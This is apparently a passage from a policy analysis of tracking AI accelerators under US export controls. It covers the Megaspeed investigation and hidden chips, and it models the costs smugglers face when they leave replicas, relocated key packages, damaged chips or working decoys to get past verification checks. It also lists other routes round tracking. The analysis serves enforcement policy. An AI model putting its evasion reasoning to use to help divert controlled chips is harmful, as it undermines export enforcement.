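The Megaspeed case shows how hard it can be to confirm even that a buyer's chips are present. US officials suspect that some of Megaspeed's chips went to China, but the company has categorically denied smuggling. The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that Malaysia is investigating whether a Megaspeed subsidiary re-exported hardware it had imported.

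Grunewald describes an audit that Nvidia carried out in late 2025 at the US government's request. Nvidia located about 86,000 of the 136,000 chips but could not find the other 50,000. It said it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them told reporters that they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said that it had identified "substantially" all of the chips after visiting more warehouses, but it has not said how many were there.

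Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, gave the Senate Banking Committee an innocent explanation for some of the unused equipment on 3 December 2026. He testified that it was still in boxes awaiting deployment, according to *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says* (The News International, 2026). But he also said that Nvidia had stopped supplying Megaspeed in June 2025 after meeting resistance when it tried to examine certain units. In a closed interview two days before his testimony, he could not recall or did not know why the sales had stopped, according to a summary by House Republicans cited in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026).

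Other records are ambiguous. Grunewald notes that New York Times reporters found only two employees at Megaspeed's Singapore office in 2025. That is very few for a company with billions of dollars of hardware, but it could have hired other companies to house and run its servers. It also had a real and generally legal business renting chips in Southeast Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese companies.

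If the officials' suspicion is correct, the chips Megaspeed rented out gave it a plausible reason to buy more. The 50,000 chips still attracted attention because import records listed them. Chips bought secretly from someone else would not have left a shortfall.

Nvidia's sales records may not have been enough to find that shortfall. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg found further imports after Nvidia had cut Megaspeed off.

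### Evidence from the hidden chips

Officials can find empty buildings and idle machines by checking a declared fleet. But to find hidden chips, they need either a complete registry, supported by records such as the foundry's list of dies, or evidence from where the chips are running.

Avellar and Grunewald explain that the International Atomic Energy Agency's early safeguards relied heavily on routine inspections of individual facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. The agency later began to judge each country as a whole, using a much wider range of information.

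One accelerator found in a prohibited country can matter more than thousands of compliant answers from elsewhere. *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Bloomberg traced a GB300 rack in a Shanghai data centre to Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker. The data centre had links to Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive (no relation to Jensen Huang). Gigabyte is investigating, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Taiwan's Gigabyte Probes Reports About Nvidia Server Found in China* (2026).

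The rack is evidence that restricted hardware reached China, whatever the sellers' records showed. It does not show how many other racks did, and the company that built it may not be the one that diverted it. With a complete registry, investigators could use the chips' identities to find the last recorded owner and ask where that owner's other chips were.

Financial documents can also expose the users of hidden chips. According to Chinese financing filings that Grunewald cites, Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers in China. The filings identify the owner as a drone distributor that bought the servers from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the filings. If they are accurate, they document an arrangement that telemetry from a compliant fleet in Malaysia or Singapore could not have revealed.

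Scher and Thiergart expect officials to get better results from tracking chips through their narrow supply chain than from searching directly for secret data centres. These may be hard to detect, and advances in distributed training could let many small sites work together as one.

### Honest companies with idle chips

Low use is common and often innocent. A company may receive its accelerators before its building has power, lose a large customer or keep spare capacity for busy periods. Even the supercomputing centre that Cui and colleagues studied used its GPUs about half the time or less.

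Suppose 1,000 companies own accelerators, and ten of them have secretly sold their chips and left empty racks. If a usage check flags all ten, along with 10% of the honest companies, it will produce 109 alarms, 99 of them false. The check would still be useful for choosing whom to inspect, but it would be a poor basis for punishment. It would also miss every company that keeps working chips as decoys.

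Attestation can clear many honest owners. If all of an owner's idle chips respond to attestation requests from the right country, none are missing, and export officials have no reason to insist that anyone use them. Boxed chips can't respond, so inspectors would have to open some boxes and test the contents. The cost of delay to the owner can help inspectors decide how urgent this is. If accelerators lose their value evenly over five years, 50,000 of them at $34,000 each would lose about $340 million in a year on a shelf. Owners have a strong reason to avoid that loss, so inspectors have grounds to ask for an explanation of a long delay.

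Telemetry also raises privacy concerns. Detailed logs of power and utilisation could reveal when a company starts and ends a large training run and how many chips it uses. A cloud company's logs could also expose its customers' plans. Nvidia would hold this information about many competing firms, and a government might want it for purposes other than export control. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without restraint could compromise sensitive information, hinder innovation and concentrate power. They suggest limiting verification to large-scale computing, vetting the monitoring devices and using technology that keeps the data confidential.

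A monthly electricity bill may be enough for a verifier to spot an idle fleet. Over 30 days, the 10,000 accelerators in the earlier example would use 720 megawatt-hours if idle and 5,040 under full load. The owner could keep the detailed logs and give the verifier only a hash of them, which would reveal any later changes if an investigation required the originals. More detailed monitoring would help to find hidden chips in the same building. But if the hidden chips were elsewhere and the decoys had paying customers, even second-by-second data would look like that of an ordinary busy data centre.

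## When substitution is the cheapest way round tracking

A fleet of working decoys is an expensive way to mislead a verifier, because every decoy is a real accelerator. A smuggler who can pass a check with an empty casing has no reason to buy a working decoy. Stricter checks raise the cost of the substitute until another way round tracking becomes cheaper or smuggling is no longer profitable.

### A model of the smuggler's choice

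Suppose a company buys an accelerator for use in Malaysia, sells it in China and leaves a substitute behind to satisfy the verifier. On average, this makes a profit if

*V* > *S* + *qL*

where, for each diverted accelerator:

- *V* is the resale premium, the price the company gets in China minus the price it paid.
- *S* is the cost of the substitute, including labour and breakages.
- *q* is the chance of a penalty, meaning that the authorities both catch the company and make it pay.
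- *L* is what the company loses if they do.

Recent prices are easiest to find for servers with eight of Nvidia's B300 GPUs, the successor to the B200. Such a server costs about $550,000 from the factory in the United States, according to *倒卖B300* (2026) in the Chinese business magazine Caijing (财经杂志). In April 2026 sellers in Shenzhen asked 5.5 million to 7 million yuan for one. The higher figure is about $1 million, according to The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*. The asking price passed 15 million yuan (about $2.1 million) in September and 17 million (about $2.4 million) by 10 October. On 9 November Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, put the black-market price at $2.8 million. By 26 November sellers were asking up to $3.4 million, five to six times the US price, according to Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned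 Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*.

A smuggler probably earns less than these prices suggest. Caijing describes a market full of swindlers and middlemen, many of whom have no servers to sell. One dealer searched for B300s for two months without completing a deal. Real middlemen take a share of the premium, but each one also puts some distance between the owner and the authorities.

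At $2.8 million a server, each accelerator sells for $350,000 in China, compared with about $69,000 in the United States. Both per-accelerator prices include an eighth of the rest of the server. The premium *V* is therefore about $281,000.

The penalty is harder to estimate. As passed, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows criminal fines of up to $1 million per violation and up to 20 years in prison. BIS can also impose a civil fine of $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. If a company that is caught loses the $350,000 it received and pays a fine of twice the accelerator's US price, *L* is about $488,000. This estimate leaves out prison, which may worry an individual smuggler more than any fine.

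### What each check forces a smuggler to buy

If inspectors only read labels and count boxes, the smuggler needs just a replica. Nobody publishes prices for replicas, but $1,000 per accelerator, or $8,000 for a dummy server, is a reasonable guess. Even at ten times that price, a replica would cost less than 4% of the premium.

If the verifier asks for attestation but the key is on a separate part, the smuggler can leave that part in Malaysia. The part costs nothing extra because it came with the accelerator, but the smuggler must pay to move the package to another board. If a move costs about as much as a repair in China, roughly $2,000, and one move in 20 destroys the package, breakages add $17,500 per accelerator, for a total of about $20,000.

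When the signing key is in the die, a leftover board can no longer sign. The cheapest way to produce a genuine B300 signature may be to use a damaged B300 whose security circuits still work. That chip can sign only under its own identity, so it would pass a check against a registry that counts a company's valid identities, but not against one that lists which chips the company bought.

Damaged chips may not be cheap either, because a smuggler would have to outbid the repair shops that Gamers Nexus described. A plausible guess is that they would sell for half the US price, or about $34,000. Supply would also be short, since few accelerators fail each year and some of those that do can't sign anything.

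A timed performance test rules out damaged chips as decoys, so the smuggler has to leave behind a whole working accelerator, which costs about $69,000. If the registry lists every chip by its identity, the decoy has to be the registered accelerator itself, and the smuggler can sell only one that the registry doesn't list. Renting out the decoy may cover most or all of its cost.

The $69,000 is therefore an upper estimate for the decoy. The smuggler's main difficulty would be finding unlisted accelerators near the US price. If tracking made them so scarce that they cost $300,000 outside China, the premium would shrink to $50,000.

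### The break-even point

Substitution pays as long as the chance of a penalty is below (*V* − *S*) / *L*. The result depends heavily on prices in China. According to DIGITIMES, servers with eight B200s sold there for $420,000 to $490,000 in July 2025, only about 50% above the US price. At the middle of that range, the premium was about $19,000 per accelerator. The table uses the same assumptions for both dates.

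| Check | Cheapest substitute | Cost per accelerator, November 2026 | Break-even chance of a penalty, November 2026 | Break-even chance of a penalty, July 2025 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Labels and counts only | Replica | $1,000 | 57% | 14% |
| Attestation with a separable key | The small part that holds the key | $20,000 | 54% | 11% |
| Attestation with a key in the die | A damaged chip that still responds | $34,000 | 51% | 0% |
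| Key in the die and a timed performance test | A whole working accelerator | $69,000 | 44% | Never pays |

In July 2025 a smuggler who had to leave a whole accelerator behind would have lost money even with no risk of a penalty. In November 2026 the same smuggler would profit on average as long as the chance of a penalty was below 44%. Forcing smugglers to leave whole accelerators behind instead of replicas now deters them about as much as raising the chance of a penalty by 14 percentage points.

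These figures assume the smuggler keeps the whole premium. If middlemen took half, the break-even chance would fall to about 40% for a replica and 21% for a whole accelerator.

Suppose instead that the chance of a penalty stays at 25% and only the price in China changes. Using a replica then becomes profitable once a B300 server sells for more than about $1.1 million. The threshold is $1.2 million for a separable key, $1.5 million for a damaged chip and $1.8 million for a whole accelerator. None of the four would have been profitable at April's price of about $1 million. The June price was over 8 million yuan, or about $1.1 million (James 2026, *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*), which is roughly the threshold for a replica. By September all four would have been profitable.

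The model treats the cost of the substitute and the chance of a penalty as separate, but a better check usually raises both. Once a substitution is discovered, the authorities still have to impose a penalty.

### From a failed check to a penalty

Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and the server makers are liable for what a reseller does with their products only if they know the reseller intends to divert them. But they can't avoid liability by choosing not to look, because warning signs in a transaction oblige them to ask questions. Foreign resellers are liable too. BIS can fine them on its own authority, but a criminal case requires the Justice Department to have them arrested and extradited. A shell company with no American assets can ignore the fine, and its owners may avoid arrest. One of the three men charged in the Super Micro case has still not appeared in court.

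The chance of a penalty is the chance of detection multiplied by the chance that the authorities can then collect it. If attestation exposed every missing chip but the authorities collected in only three cases out of ten, the chance of a penalty would be 30%, which is below every break-even figure for November 2026 in the table.

The current chance of detection is also unknown, because nobody knows how many chips smugglers move. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that 100,000 controlled GPUs reached China illegally in 2024. *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (Mulligan, 2025) gives a plausible range of tens of thousands to a million. If investigators had traced 10,000 of those chips, the detection rate would have been 10% on the central estimate but 1% on the highest. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, says its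 count of diverted chips is almost certainly too low, because it covers only six months of government records and includes only chips named in the available documents.

Chips can be detected at their destination. Liu, in *Nvidia’s Powerful B300 Chips Spotted on Chinese State-Owned Network*, reports that Lava, an Israeli security firm, found 32 B300s, only enough for four servers, through monitoring systems linked to China Telecom's network. A smuggler who leaves perfect substitutes in Malaysia can still be caught this way, as long as investigators can trace the chips to their last registered owner.

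### Ways round tracking that need no substitute

A smuggler will compare substitution with methods that need no replica or spare chip.

Chips older than Blackwell are an obvious way to avoid tracking, because Nvidia's fleet service offers no attestation for them. Demand for these chips is strong. James reports that the price of five-year-old A100 servers in China had tripled to as much as $82,000.

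A smuggler who diverts a chip before it is installed needs no substitute until someone expects the chip to be running, because a boxed chip can't answer a challenge. In late 2024, BIS found advanced chips still boxed at a Megaspeed site in Malaysia and took this as a sign that they might be bound for China, according to *美가 막은 엔비디아 AI칩, 어떻게 中으로 흘러갔나* (정, 2026), a Korean summary of a Financial Times investigation. A deadline for each chip's first answer would limit this option.

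A registered chip can go offline and stop responding. This costs nothing at first, but Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, expect officials to give priority to chips that stop responding. Going offline suits a shell company that plans to close anyway, but a company that wants to keep buying chips has more reason to pay for substitutes.

A Chinese company can rent accelerators in a foreign data centre without moving any of them. Tang and Tran called cloud access "a path of least resistance" in February 2026, before the November rule restricted it.

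A shell company that sells an accelerator, leaves nothing in its place and faces a 30% chance of a penalty has an expected profit of about $135,000. A verifier who finds the chip missing is too late to prevent that sale but can prevent the next one. If BIS cuts off a buyer as soon as one of its batches is found to be missing, and each diverted batch has probability *d* of being noticed, the buyer can divert 1/*d* batches on average, or ten if *d* is 10% and two if it is 50%. The dummies in the Super Micro case were valuable because they kept the supply open, with new orders allegedly following within days of the staged audit.

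Closing one route can also make another more attractive. Tang and Tran warned that stricter cloud rules could push Chinese companies towards buying hardware, including from smugglers. The first sign of stricter limits on renting came in early November, when Downing reported that Nvidia was imposing a 51% non-Chinese quota on its partners abroad. Stan (2026) reports in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* that sellers have offered thousands of B300s since the government's own rule took effect. Two people familiar with the sales said the chips had been meant for data centres that rent to Chinese companies.

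The surplus gives smugglers a new source of accelerators outside China while asking prices inside China are still rising. This does not show that the chips are going to China. Data centres in Asia are also trying to rent their spare capacity to American customers, and a Shenzhen vendor said he also sold Nvidia chips to Russians and Iranians.

Some researchers estimate that the January policy could let Chinese companies legally buy almost a million H200s, which would leave less reason to smuggle that model. But Tang and Tran note that Beijing has been approving imports selectively. The policy also doesn't cover B300s, so it does nothing to lower the premium on them.

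Some buyers may not need to evade location checks. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* found that at least two of Nvidia's customers in California have Chinese owners. These companies' accelerators could answer every location challenge while in the United States, and the owners might still have access to them.

### Whether raising the cost is enough

Supporters of tracking argue that it is useful even if it can be evaded. Avellar and Grunewald argue that a check is worth having if it makes evasion more expensive, and they would combine several checks so that a smuggler has to defeat all of them. Mulligan argues that an early warning lets BIS direct its few investigators to the right places, which raises the risk for smugglers even if some still get through. The experts whom Tang and Tran consulted valued location checks for narrowing the search, but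 did not regard them as proof against diversion.

The cost of tracking supports this view. The highest estimate for a network of landmark servers is $12.5 million a year, about the same as the current premium on 44 B300s. A network that stopped even a few hundred diversions a year would cost smugglers far more than it cost the verifier.

A Chinese AI company that depends on smugglers gets about a sixth as much computing power for its money as a US buyer. A billion dollars buys about 14,500 B300s at the US server price, but only about 2,400 at $3.4 million a server. Tracking can't explain the high price, since no law yet requires it. Semafor's *Supply crunch drives Nvidia prices in China* attributes the spring price rise to a crackdown on smuggling and to soaring demand.

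Sceptics can cite the same prices as evidence that higher costs have not ended the trade, since buyers are paying five or six times the normal amount. Scarcity also raises the premium, so smugglers can afford to spend more on substitutes. The price rise between April and November made all four kinds of substitution profitable at a 25% chance of a penalty. Tracking that reduces supply without raising the chance of a penalty could therefore make the remaining smuggling more profitable.

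This calculation may not apply to a government at all, because a government wants the computing power rather than the resale profit. An American fine also means little to a state laboratory in China. Tang and Tran consider US leverage inherently limited once chips are in China. Mulligan acknowledges that the need for highly specialised tools to remove a key from a die may not deter a motivated actor, given the stakes. Private Chinese companies are more exposed to US pressure, and The Standard reports that many of them avoid holding Nvidia hardware on their own books for fear of American sanctions.

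Higher costs can also drive buyers to other suppliers. Semafor reports that some of China's biggest technology companies are scrambling for Huawei's chips, which no American registry would cover. Tang and Tran warn that each new layer of monitoring may shorten the time American companies have influence over China's AI industry. An official who wants to slow China down this year may accept that loss. The warning is a stronger objection to monitoring if the aim is to keep Chinese companies dependent on American hardware.

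How well tracking holds up against a determined state depends largely on whether the state has to pay for an attack once or for every chip. Suppose a government laboratory spends $50 million learning how to copy an accelerator's key, and can then repeat the attack at almost no cost. Over 10,000 chips, that is $5,000 each, which a state could easily afford. If every die also needed $300,000 of laboratory work, attacking 10,000 chips would cost more than $3 billion, and the government could get the same accelerators for less by paying smugglers the November premium.
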